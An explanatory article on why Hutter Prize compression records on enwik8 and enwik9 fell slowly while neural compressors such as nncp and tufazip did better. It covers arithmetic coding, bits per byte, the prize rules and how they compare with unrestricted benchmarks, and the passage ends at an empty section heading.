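# Why Hutter Prize records fell slowly while neural language models became far better compressors

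## How does predicting text compress it, and what do bits per byte measure?

The Hutter Prize is a standing cash award for lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that a program can restore every byte. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, founded it in 2006. Contestants all compress the same text, which was originally enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a March 2006 dump of English Wikipedia. Since 2020 it has been enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same dump. On the prize's home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Hutter explains that he chose this contest because intelligence is a slippery concept, while "file sizes are hard numbers".

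The Hutter Prize record falls by a percent or two at a time. Meanwhile, neural language models, the programs behind chatbots, have become far better at predicting text, and better prediction allows better compression. These models appear to beat the prize's record by a wide margin, but judging how much of that lead is real requires a little information theory.

### Why a small file might be a sign of intelligence

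Hutter argues that compressing text depends on predicting it. The Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* gives the example of a string of a thousand digits that begins 14159 and ends 01989. Someone who recognises the digits of π can shorten the string and predict the next digit, while someone who sees only noise can do neither. Prose works in the same way, though less cleanly. The more easily a reader could have guessed a word, the less a compressor has to store for it. To show what guessing requires, Hutter deletes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML and asks what a reader needs to know to restore them. A reader can recover a few by matching patterns in the surrounding words, but others require knowledge of English grammar or markup languages, and one requires the ability to count.

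Matt Mahoney runs the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a related ranking of compressors on enwik9. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) argues that a machine would pass the Turing test if it could compute P(s), the probability that people would write the string s, for every s. Given a question q, the machine could compute the probability of each answer a as P(qa)/P(q) and reply with the same distribution of answers as a person. A judge exchanging typed messages with both could not tell them apart. Mahoney also relies on a theorem, proved by Hutter in 2000, that the best an agent can do in an unknown but computable environment is assume that the environment is controlled by the shortest program consistent with its observations.

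Both arguments concern a perfect compressor, and neither shows how much a one percent reduction in file size matters. About a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and XML markup, where better compression may have little to do with understanding. Later evidence gives the idea more support. *tufazip* (He, 2026), an account of building a neural compressor for enwik9, cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that a language model's average benchmark score closely tracks how well it compresses outside text. It still calls compression of a single file a limited measure and lists rival definitions of intelligence, such as François Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

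### From probabilities to bits

A compressor consists of a model and a coder. The model estimates how likely each possible next symbol is, and the coder gives short codes to likely symbols. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) treats coding as solved because efficient and optimal methods exist. No general procedure can find the best model, so nearly all the competition is over models.

Encoding a symbol takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. One bit can distinguish two equally likely options, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. A symbol with probability 1/8 therefore takes three bits, one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten, and one with probability 1 takes none. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that no code can be shorter on average if the model's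 probabilities are the true ones.

If a model of a four-symbol alphabet always gives A probability 1/2, B 1/4, and C and D 1/8 each, the message ABCD takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 bits. Equivalently, the model gives the whole message a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/512, or 2⁻⁹.

Arithmetic coding is the method that turns this sum into an actual file. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into slices, one per symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. It keeps the slice belonging to the symbol that came, cuts that slice in the same way, and carries on:

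| Symbol | Probability | Interval that remains | Width | Bits so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1/8 | 3 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.34375 to 0.359375 | 1/64 | 6 |
| D | 1/8 | 0.357421875 to 0.359375 | 1/512 | 9 |

Any number in the last interval identifies the message, and the coder outputs one with a short binary expansion. Here that number is 183/512, or 0.010110111 in binary, and the file is the nine digits after the point. The decoder runs the same model, so it divides the interval from 0 to 1 into the same slices. The number lies in A's slice, so the decoder writes A and repeats the procedure inside that slice.

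(Nine bits is actually worse than no model at all, since two bits per symbol would have done the job in eight. The model expected half the symbols to be A and got one. On a message that fits its expectations, such as AAAABBCD, it needs 14 bits against 16. A model is a bet on the text, and a bad bet makes the file longer.)

The probabilities in this example are all powers of one half, so it doesn't show arithmetic coding's main advantage. Older schemes such as Huffman coding, when they code symbols one at a time, use a whole number of bits for each, so even a symbol that is 90 percent certain takes a full bit when it ideally needs only 0.15. Arithmetic coding adds up the fractions and rounds only at the end of the message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) puts the total overhead below two bits for a message of any length, apart from a negligible loss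 due to the finite precision of computer arithmetic.

A language model fits this scheme because it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from a large amount of text, minimises its cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that did come next. The loss multiplied by the number of tokens is the length of the file an arithmetic coder would write, so we can work out how far a model compresses a text from the model's loss on it, without running a coder.

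The compressor and decompressor must compute exactly the same probabilities. Mahoney uses this requirement to explain why people cannot compress text even though they understand it very well. People predict text well, but they cannot reproduce their predictions exactly, because neurons are noisy and no two people agree on every probability. A deterministic program can be run again during decompression to get the same probabilities.

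### Converting a loss into bits per byte

Two details stand between a published loss and a file size. Researchers usually compute the loss with natural logarithms, which gives a unit called the nat, and one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. They also average over tokens, while files come in bytes. The total in bits is the loss times the number of tokens, divided by ln 2. Dividing by the number of bytes gives:

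**bits per byte = (loss in nats per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)**

*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this form. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) omits the token count from its formula because its loss is already summed over the text. Mixing up the two conventions makes the answer wrong by a factor equal to the number of tokens.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token on enwik9, and its tokens average 4.2 bytes. That loss equals 2.0/0.693 = 2.89 bits per token, or 2.89/4.2 = 0.69 bits per byte. Uncompressed data takes 8 bits per byte, so enwik9's billion bytes would shrink to about 86 MB.

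Papers on language models more often report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. The invented model's perplexity is about 7.4, meaning that on average it is as unsure as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. This number is hard to interpret without knowing the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. If a second model used tokens half as long, averaging 2.1 bytes, and compressed enwik9 to the same 86 MB, it would spread the same bits over twice as many tokens, so its loss would be 1.0 nat per token and its perplexity only 2.7. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) notes that per-token perplexity is biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences. Bits per byte avoids this bias because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Perplexity per byte or per word would also work, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation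 of Language Models* (2024) lists both as alternatives.

A bits-per-byte score measures a model and its tokenizer together, because the tokenizer affects how many tokens a text becomes and how many bits the model spends on each. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) argues that the common description of bits per byte as "tokenizer-agnostic" goes too far. This is no drawback when comparing compressors, since the model and tokenizer compress the text together.

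Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the prize's record in September 2024 with a total of 110,793,128 bytes. Multiplying that by eight to get bits, then dividing by the billion bytes in the original file, gives 0.886 bits per byte. The hypothetical model, at 0.69, seems to beat the record by more than a fifth.

### Who pays for the model

The comparison is unfair because the 86 MB leave out the model needed to restore the file, while the record's 110.8 MB already include the decompression program.

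Hutter measures compression with a two-part code. If M is the model and X the data, the total length is L(M) + log₂(1/P(X|M)), which is the length of the model plus the length of the data once the model is known. An entrant can shrink either term to almost nothing by letting the other grow. A model that gives every possible file the same probability takes almost no space to describe but compresses nothing. At the other extreme, Hutter imagines a 1 GB "decompressor" that simply prints enwik9 from an empty archive, which would be unbeatable if only the archive counted. Counting both parts removes the incentive to do this. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* observes that a system that memorises the answers has only moved them from the archive into the model, where they still count towards the total.

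Counting a model's size as part of the compressed output can make its score far worse. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tested the smallest Qwen3 language model on 1 MB of news articles that appeared a year after the model's release, so they were unlikely to be in its training data. The model reached 0.80 bits per byte, while the ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03. But the model's 600 million parameters (learned numbers, also called weights) take up 600 MB at one byte each. Including them raises the score to about 4,801 bits per byte, some 600 times the 8 bits per byte of uncompressed text. The weights stay the same size however long the text is, so they add less per byte to a longer text. Greene estimates that this model would need about 2.9 GB of similar text before it beat zstd, another ordinary compressor.

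The invented model leads the record by 25 MB before counting its weights and program, so those must total less than 25 MB for it to stay ahead. At one byte per weight, that allows at most 25 million weights, a twenty-fourth as many as the model Greene tested.

A compressor can use a large network without sending its weights. The compressor and decompressor start from the same untrained network, and both train it on the text as they go. The decompressor has recovered everything up to the current point, so it can repeat each training step exactly. The network adds only its code to the size of the entry, but this method takes much computing time and predicts poorly early in the file.

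### How far could enwik9 shrink?

Nobody knows the smallest possible size of enwik9, and no program can compute it. The usual benchmark comes from an experiment on people. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a subject guess a text letter by letter, using an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, and counted the guesses each letter took. When the subject could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 cases out of 100.

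An identical twin of the subject, guessing in the same order, could turn the list of guess counts back into letters, so the list can replace the text. From the frequencies of those counts, Shannon derived a lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter and an upper bound of 1.3, and spoke of roughly one bit per letter. The bounds differ because the counts don't record how sure the subject was of each guess. A correct first guess may have had a probability of 99 percent or 30 percent. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney ran the game with a compression program whose true score was known. From where that score fell between the two bounds, he concluded that English carries 1.1 bits per character or less.

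Hutter uses the lower bound of 0.6 bits per character, which implies that people might compress enwik9's billion characters to about 75 MB. The upper bound gives 163 MB, and the prize's record has been smaller than that for a long time.

The 75 MB figure is uncertain. Shannon acknowledged "considerable sampling error", and Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019) that his only subject was his spouse. They repeated the game online with 683 people and 172,954 predictions, and found that small samples may underestimate the entropy. Their own estimate was about 1.22 bits per character, which would be 153 MB, but it is for newspaper sentences in capitals without punctuation. Mahoney estimates that normal capitalization and punctuation add about a quarter of a bit per character, while the XML in enwik9 compresses easily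 and lowers the average. The current record of 0.886 therefore doesn't prove that its program predicts English better than people do.

The 0.6 figure bounds the uncertainty about a letter when the reader has seen the previous 100 letters, and more context could bring it below 0.6. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) played Shannon's game with four language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. On web text, the number of bits needed per character fell within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context and kept falling slowly out to about 10,000, with no sign of levelling off. Hutter allows for this by treating 75 MB as a guess at what people could manage and accepting that computers may some day do better.

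## How fast did the prize records fall, and what did the rules shut out?

The record is still far above Hutter's 75 MB. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, he forecasts an improvement of at most one percent a year for the next 20 years or so. He allows that somebody might achieve 20 percent tomorrow, but nobody has so far. The table lists every winning entry and the program that set the starting point for each file.

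| File | Date | Program | Author | Total size (bytes) | Bits per byte | Gain | Award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| enwik8 | Mar 2006 | paq8f | Matt Mahoney | 18,324,887 | 1.466 | baseline | none |
| enwik8 | Sep 2006 | paq8hp5 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 17,073,018 | 1.366 | 6.8% | €3,416 |
| enwik8 | May 2007 | paq8hp12 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 16,481,655 | 1.319 | 3.5% | €1,732 |
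| enwik8 | May 2009 | decomp8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 15,949,688 | 1.276 | 3.2% | €1,614 |
| enwik8 | Nov 2017 | phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 15,284,944 | 1.223 | 4.2% | €2,085 |
| enwik9 | Jul 2019 | phda9 v1.8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | baseline | none |
| enwik9 | May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | 1.1% | €9,000 |
| enwik9 | Jul 2023 | fast-cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | 1.0% | €5,187 |
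| enwik9 | Feb 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | 1.4% | €6,911 |
| enwik9 | Sep 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | 1.6% | €7,950 |

On enwik8 the total fell by 16.6 percent between 2006 and 2017, or about 1.5 percent a year. Most of the drop came early. Rhatushnyak submitted six versions within five weeks in 2006, and by May 2007 the total was 10 percent below the baseline. Over the next decade it fell by only 0.7 percent a year. On enwik9 the total fell by 5.0 percent between July 2019 and September 2024, almost exactly the one percent a year that Hutter forecast. At that rate the record would take nearly forty years to reach 75 MB.

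(The scores on enwik9 are lower partly because these programs learn as they read, and a file ten times as long gives them more to learn from. Comparing a score on one file with a score on the other would be a mistake.)

The awards in the table add up to €37,895. The Hutter Prize home page gives a total of €29,945, which leaves out the latest award. The FAQ lists Margaritov's award as €8,260, not €9,000.

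At the end of June 2026, the home page still listed fx2-cmix as the record holder, and challengers needed a total below 109,685,197 bytes. Ibrahim Marcouch built cmix-lex on top of fx2-cmix, and *cmix-obias* (2026) extends cmix-lex. *cmix-obias* reports that its archive restores enwik9 exactly, but gives no total size. Neither program was among the winners on the June page.

Progress has been faster without the prize's limits. In 2026, tufazip, a neural network by He that learns as it compresses, brought enwik9 down to 105.39 MB. It takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs, and a dozen hybrid compressors can already beat it, as Downing reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (2026).

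### How the winning programs work

Every winner has used context mixing and built on PAQ, a family of compressors that Mahoney started. These programs predict the file one bit at a time. Hundreds of small models each use a different part of the preceding text, called a context, such as the last three characters, the current word or the cell above in a table. Each model records what followed its context earlier in the file and uses that record to estimate the probability that the next bit is 1. A mixer combines these probabilities into one, which goes to the arithmetic coder.

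The mixer converts each probability p into ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero for a 50 percent forecast and moves further from zero as the forecast becomes more certain. The mixer then multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up and converts the sum back into a probability. Suppose one model gives the next bit a 90 percent chance of being 1, another gives it 60 percent, and both weights are 1. The converted forecasts are about 2.20 and 0.41, and their sum, about 2.60, converts back to 93 percent. The combined forecast is more certain than either model's because the second forecast adds a little evidence to the first.

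Once the real bit is known, the mixer changes each model's weight in proportion to the mixer's own error and to how far that model's forecast was from 50 percent. The first model's weight moves about five times as much as the second's, up if the bit is 1 and down if it is 0. The program soon relies on the models that work well on the kind of text it is reading.

The prize has only ever excluded large neural networks, and this mixer is already a very small one. The cmix line, which Knoll began, also contains a network bigger than the mixer, an LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard design for neural language models before the Transformer replaced it. In fx2-cmix, the LSTM's forecast is one more input to the mixing.

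Margaritov's starlit added a trick that later winners kept, which was to sort the Wikipedia articles so that similar ones sit next to each other. A program that has just processed an article about one French village can predict the text of an article about another village better than that of an article on organic chemistry. Orav and Knoll (2024) made their own ordering for *fx2-cmix*. They used a commercial language model to turn each article into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content, reduced each list to a single number and sorted the articles by it. They then grouped neighbouring articles into clusters, restored the original order within each cluster, and moved some types of page, such as disambiguation pages, to the end by hand. A large neural network therefore contributed to the current record, but the entry contains only the resulting order, which takes up far less space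 than the network would.

The time limit also shut out a better compressor. In 2021, Knoll submitted cmix-hp, which compressed better than starlit, but Hutter turned it down. Starlit had taken 67 hours on a machine where the limit was 60, and Hutter let that pass once. He told Knoll that cmix-hp was too slow "by any measure" and asked him to halve its running time (Hutter and Mahoney, 2021, *HKCP Time*, email exchange).

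Two years later Kumar won with fast-cmix. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which has no hardware limits, lists it at 113.75 MB and cmix-hp at 113.71 MB, so the two compress almost equally well. But fast-cmix took about a third less time (not necessarily on the same machine). The level of compression that won in 2023 had therefore existed since 2021, and Kumar made it fast enough to fit within the prize's time limit.

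Orav and Knoll made the same kind of trade within fx2-cmix. They removed 16 of cmix's predictors and mixers and stopped updating the mixers' weights when the error was small. They used the time saved for a more elaborate version of fxcm, the PAQ-style model that Orav had introduced in the previous winning entry. In the case of cmix-obias, its developers say that 15 optimisations made the program 76 percent faster, which left time for a larger LSTM.

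### Are the winners learning language or formatting?

Some of the extra work in fx2-cmix does concern language. The program reduces words to their stems, so that it treats "compress" and "compressed" as related, and it recognises articles, conjunctions and prepositions. It keeps four streams of recent words, two of which leave out many of the grammatical words. A model that skips "of" and "the" can predict the word after "the capital of the" directly from "capital". Orav and Knoll credit the new word types with large improvements.

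Much of the rest concerns Wikipedia's page layout. The notes for *fx-cmix*, the February 2024 winner, list new contexts for tables, columns, templates, quotes, brackets and links. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk about the contest, Fraser (2026) says that nobody knows whether the winning programs are learning syntax, meaning or "just formatting". Fraser also suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9, meaning that part of their score comes from peculiarities of that file. The rules permit this, and an entry doesn't even have to be able to compress any other file.

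Hutter answers in the FAQ that tuning can bring only limited gains. He expects the major progress to come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, with hand-coded grammar playing a small part. The latest winner fits this expectation only partly. Its models learn from the file, but Orav and Knoll wrote the word categories into the program themselves. A program that learned categories such as conjunctions from enwik9 would be better evidence for the theory behind the prize.

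### What the rules count and limit

The total size under the current Hutter Prize rules is the size of the compression program plus the size of the self-extracting archive it produces. For fx2-cmix these were 441,463 and 110,351,665 bytes. The programs may not read anything else, such as a dictionary file or a website. Each must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on a speed test called Geekbench 5. Each may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, but no GPU, the type of chip on which most neural networks run. Hutter's test laptop scores about 1,427 on one core, so the limit there is 49 hours. (The FAQ still gives an older limit of 100 hours.)

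A new record must be at least one percent smaller than the last. The winner receives a share of €500,000 equal to the percentage reduction, so the smallest award is €5,000. Before Hutter pays, the author must publish the source code, and the public has at least 30 days to comment.

Hutter counts the compression program's size, even though nobody needs that program to restore the file, because an entrant could otherwise do the hard work beforehand, by hand or on a supercomputer, and hide the results in the programs. Under his rule, a handmade table of words counts twice if both the compression and decompression programs use it. He would rather entrants write a short program to build the table from enwik9.

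The hardware limits have kept out good programs from the start. In August 2006 Dmitry Shkarin's durilca beat the baseline by 1.5 percent in half an hour, while rival entries took five hours or more. But it used 1,650 MB of memory, which was over the limit at the time. The current record holder uses 95 percent of the permitted memory and 99 percent of the permitted time.

Still, the limits hurt context mixing fairly little, and far less than they hurt large neural networks. The unrestricted cmix v21 uses 31 GB of memory and takes a week, yet by Mahoney's figures its compression is only 1.9 percent better than that of fx2-cmix.

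### Why a large language model cannot win

An entry must include any pretrained model it uses, so an entry whose model is larger than the current record of about 111 MB cannot win, even if the compressed text takes no space. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, which is 140 times the size of the uncompressed file and more than 1,200 times the record. Shrinking every parameter to a single bit would still leave 8.75 GB.

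A pretrained model can take up at most about half of 111 MB, because both the compressor and the decompressor need a copy and both copies count toward the total size. That is enough for about 28 million parameters at two bytes each, with no room left for the compressed text. Very small pretrained parts can still be worth the space they take up. For example, the cmix-obias entry includes 23,002 bytes of weights that its developers trained in advance.

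Online learning, which trains the network during compression, avoids the charge for weights. The obstacle is then time. Spreading 49 hours over a billion bytes leaves about 177 microseconds per byte. Suppose the processor manages 50 billion useful operations a second and the network reads four bytes at a time. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. The largest affordable network then follows:

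- 177 microseconds at 50 billion operations a second gives 8.8 million operations per byte.
- Four bytes per token gives 35 million operations per token.
- Six operations per parameter gives **about 6 million parameters**.

The assumed speed is a rough estimate, and good code on a good processor might run faster. But even a tenfold speedup would allow only about 59 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the 70-billion-parameter model has.

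The memory limit is much looser. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so 10 GB would hold a network of around 600 million parameters, a hundred times more than the time limit allows. Context mixing suits plentiful memory and scarce time because its tables can fill gigabytes, but each prediction uses only a few entries, whereas an ordinary neural network uses nearly all its parameters for every token.

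### Is the prize testing the wrong thing?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that these exclusions have made the contest irrelevant. Gwern does not dispute the theory, but objects that AI now improves through huge models, huge training sets and specialised chips, while the prize offers one gigabyte of text and a single processor core. A large model can never save enough space on so short a text to offset its own size. Gwern calculates that an extra terabyte of weights that saved 0.01 bits per byte would offset its size only after compressing about 800 TB of text. Gwern thinks the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, and that its most lasting contribution may be that researchers use enwik8 and enwik9 as test files.

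Gwern would replace the penalty for size with a test on future text. Entrants would submit a finished system, and the organisers would later measure how well it predicted the changes people had since made to Wikipedia. Every system would have the same computing budget for its predictions. It would also receive the current champion's forecasts and score only for improving on them, so a bigger model that reproduced those forecasts would gain nothing.

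Hutter had already explained the limits in the FAQ, beginning with cost. One of the most successful contestants told him that the nearest computer with even 512 MB of memory was a 20-minute bicycle ride away. Hutter also calculated that if 10,000 people took part and half of them had to spend €100 on more memory, their spending would equal the whole prize fund. Gwern's proposal only partly addresses this concern, because it limits the computing power used for making predictions but not for training. A rich laboratory could still train a better model than anyone else. Sharing the champion's forecasts would reduce that advantage but not remove it.

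Hutter also wants to reward ideas over spending, and he argues that 100 hours of computing can reveal a better algorithm as well as 10,000 hours can. This is the weakest part of his case, because some methods only pull ahead when they are large. Gwern's example is Fabrice Bellard's nncp, a Transformer with 56 million parameters that beat cmix on enwik9 in 2021 using a GPU. The calculation above suggests that the same program would need about ten times the prize's time limit on a processor core of the assumed speed. A contest that stops at 6 million parameters could easily rank cmix above nncp.

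The ban on GPUs has a better defence. GPUs are fast when they can do the same operation on many numbers at once, so they favour algorithms that work this way. Hutter gives the example of sparse neural networks, in which most connections are absent. They looked promising but gained little from GPUs until chipmakers added support for them. Supporters of the prize connect this with what the researcher Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips. Ordinary processors are less biased, but they still favour some algorithms, as the success of context mixing shows.

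Hutter's remaining worry is that models may have memorised the test data. Anyone can download enwik9, and a large model trained on the internet has probably seen most of it, so it might predict the text well partly by recalling it. He suggests that the best large networks may only appear to beat the prize's records for this reason. Counting the model's size makes memorising pointless, but testing on future text, as Gwern proposes, would also do that and would let large models compete. However, the test would then change every year, whereas with enwik9 anyone can run the 2019 baseline and the 2024 winner on the same billion bytes and compare the results directly.

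## What do neural compressors gain on the same file without the hardware limits?

Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark is the best source for this comparison because entrants may use any chip and as much memory and time as they like. Each entry's total size still includes a zip archive of the decompressor, along with any pretrained model it needs.

The benchmark does not count the compression program, so the figure to compare for the prize's record holder, fx2-cmix, is 110,351,665 bytes.

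### How nncp learns while it compresses

When Fabrice Bellard released nncp in 2019, the best compressors already used neural networks, but mostly to mix the predictions of many hand-written models. His compressor, described in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (2019), used a network to make all the predictions.

A preprocessor first replaces common words and parts of words with symbols from a dictionary of about 16,000 entries. The compressor then works as follows:

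1. It sets up a network with fixed starting weights, which the program can generate for itself.
2. The network gives a probability to every symbol that could come next.
3. The arithmetic coder encodes the symbol that did come next, using that probability.
4. The compressor adjusts the weights to make that symbol more likely in similar places, and goes back to step 2.

The decompressor starts from the same network as the compressor and repeats every adjustment as it recovers each symbol. Both programs end up with the same trained network, so the compressed file does not need to include it.

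This means a large network adds very few bytes to the total size. Version 3 of nncp has 199 million parameters, which would take up about 400 MB at two bytes each, nearly four times the size of the compressed text. The zipped decompressor of the latest version, 3.2, is 0.63 MB.

The network does add some bytes to the compressed file indirectly, because it predicts badly until it has learned something. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 16,000 symbols needs about 14 bits to encode each one. Version 3.2 needs 1.19 bits per byte for enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9. If that tenth takes about the same number of bits in the enwik9 run, the other nine tenths need only 0.82 bits per byte.

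The larger problem is time. Language models normally train on long passages at once because the whole text is available. A decompressor can't do this because it must decode each symbol before predicting the next. Bellard (2021) explains in *NNCP v2* that the version 2 compressor follows the same slow routine so that both programs perform identical calculations. Each update covers a window of 192 symbols, and the window moves forward one symbol at a time, so the network processes a typical symbol 192 times.

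Even so, Bellard found that the Transformer learned more slowly than the LSTM he had used before. He therefore made the program stop every 500,000 symbols and retrain on the last 10 million, which adds about 20 more passes over each symbol. The decompressor can do this too, because it has already recovered those symbols. (The estimate in the previous section, that the 56-million-parameter version would need about ten times the prize's time limit, allowed for only one pass. The true figure is much higher.)

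### Why the two programs must agree to the last bit

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the steps can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of small processors, and a different GPU or a new software version may add the parts in a different order.

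A tiny difference hardly matters for a chatbot, but it can make a decompressor read the wrong symbol by shifting the boundary between two of the arithmetic coder's slices. The decompressor then trains on the wrong symbol, and the rest of the file comes out as nonsense. Online learning makes small differences more likely to cause such errors, because each update carries them into the weights, which affect every later prediction.

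Bellard wrote his own mathematical library for the first version of nncp. According to a passage from his paper in the blog post *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks by Fabrice Bellard* (2020), it used only basic 32-bit operations so that every processor would give the same result. Version 2 gave up this guarantee. It ran on PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, and used 16-bit numbers for speed. The instructions for that version, *pytorch nncp*, warn that a different machine usually cannot decompress the output, so anyone who archived a file with it and then replaced their graphics card might have been unable to recover the file.

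### What one graphics card bought

Bellard tested two sizes of network for version 2 on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. These are the compressed sizes in bytes, without the programs:

| Program | enwik8 | enwik9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cmix v18 | 14,838,332 | 115,714,367 |
| nncp v2, 56 million parameters | 15,600,675 | 114,217,584 |
| nncp v2, 187 million parameters | 15,020,691 | 112,219,309 |

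Both networks produced larger files than cmix on enwik8, by 5.1 and 1.2 percent, but smaller files on enwik9, by 1.3 and 3.0 percent. Context mixing learns quickly from little text, and the networks needed the longer file to overtake it. More than tripling the parameters reduced the compressed size of enwik9 by only 1.7 percent and increased the running time by about 65 percent.

In August 2021 Knoll released cmix v19, which passed both of these networks without a GPU, so their lead over cmix had not required one. The new version sorted the Wikipedia articles as starlit had done and borrowed from Knoll's own cmix-hp. Its total was 3.6 percent lower than the previous version's. By then, though, Bellard had moved on to version 3.1, which was ahead of cmix again.

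The latest version of nncp, 3.2, dates from October 2023. Bellard's results page, *NNCP*, gives a total of 107,261,318 bytes, or 0.858 bits per byte, which is 2.8 percent below fx2-cmix. The same RTX 3090 took about 67 hours to compress the file and nearly as long to decompress it. Orav and Knoll reported in *fx2-cmix* that decompression took about 65 hours on a single processor core. The two programs therefore take similar amounts of time, but nncp does far more arithmetic.

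nncp breaks the prize's ban on GPUs, and 67 hours is also more than the 49 allowed on Hutter's laptop. Without the GPU it would take far longer. At the 50 billion operations a second assumed earlier, a network with 199 million parameters would need about ten weeks for a single pass over enwik9. On the other hand, its 7.6 GB of memory is within the prize's 10 GB. It would also be small enough to win. Counting the program a second time, as the prize's rules would, gives about 107.9 MB, and a new record needs less than 109.7 MB. Speed is the only thing keeping nncp from the prize.

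But a fast chip doesn't guarantee better compression than context mixing. Knoll also wrote tensorflow-compress, which predicts with an LSTM alone. Between July 2020 and August 2022, its total fell from 159.8 MB to 113.6 MB as Knoll improved the program and moved to better GPUs. In March 2026, Knoll released a successor, jax-compress, which runs on a TPU, Google's AI chip. It uses the article order from fx2-cmix and takes 31 hours instead of tensorflow-compress's 81, but its total is 113.4 MB, almost the same. Both totals are nearly 3 percent larger than that of fx2-cmix, which runs on one ordinary core.

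### What happens if the network arrives already trained?

Bellard also wrote *ts_zip*, which takes the opposite approach to nncp. It uses RWKV 169M v4, a small language model pretrained mostly on English text, and does not train it further, so it can run at up to 1 MB a second on an RTX 4090. At that speed, enwik9 would take about 17 minutes. The calculations are fully reproducible, so a file compressed on one GPU can be decompressed on another GPU or on a CPU.

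The two approaches make a good comparison because the networks are of similar size:

| Program | enwik8 | enwik9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ts_zip, pretrained, 169 million parameters | 1.106 | 1.084 |
| nncp v3.2, learns from the file | 1.193 | 0.853 |

The scores are in bits per byte and exclude the sizes of the programs and weights. ts_zip is 7 percent better than nncp on enwik8 because it is pretrained and avoids the bad predictions nncp makes early on. On enwik9, even with its model excluded, it is much worse than nncp and 23 percent worse than fx2-cmix.

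ts_zip's scores also help to explain nncp's. One could suspect that nncp does better on the longer file because the later articles are easier to predict. But a model that stays the same throughout finds the last nine tenths of enwik9 only about 2 percent easier than the first tenth, while nncp's cost per byte falls by almost a third. Most of that fall must come from what nncp learned earlier in the file, including layouts and phrases that Wikipedia repeats thousands of times.

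The total must also include the model. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Fabrice Bellard's TS Zip (2024)* gives the size of the ts_zip download as 159,228,453 bytes. This fits a model with 169 million parameters at 8 bits each, the precision Bellard uses. The download alone is larger than any recent prize entry. Adding the compressed text brings the total to about 294.7 MB, which would put ts_zip behind bzip2, a general-purpose compressor from the 1990s that scores 254.0 MB on the benchmark.

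ts_zip is still useful to someone who keeps the program installed and compresses many English files with it. It shrinks the 152 KB text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 21.7 KB, less than half of what the ordinary compressor xz manages (although the model had probably seen that book in training).

### A small head start

tufazip combines online learning with a little pretraining. Its creator, Tommy He, first trained a network of 34 million parameters offline and squeezed it into 4.33 MB, which is about one bit per parameter. That network contains two trained layers. When tufazip starts, it copies them to make a network of twelve layers and 163 million parameters, and from then on each layer learns separately from the file. The decompressor repeats the process, so only the 4.33 MB have to be in the archive.

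The total, including weights and decoder, is 105,388,353 bytes, which is 4.5 percent below fx2-cmix and 1.7 percent below nncp. The pretrained weights take up 4.33 MB, about 4 percent of the total, so they are worth including only if they shrink the compressed text by more than that.

The last 1.7 percent took much more computation. nncp ran for under three days on one home graphics card, while tufazip ran for a week on two data-centre GPUs, using about five times as many GPU-hours on much faster chips.

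Part of tufazip's lead also depends on the benchmark's scoring. The prize's rules would count its pretrained weights twice, raising its total to at least 109.7 MB. That is at most 0.97 percent below the current record, just short of the required 1 percent, so tufazip would miss the prize even without the hardware limits. nncp has no pretrained weights and would beat the record by 2.6 percent.

### Why hybrids do better than networks alone

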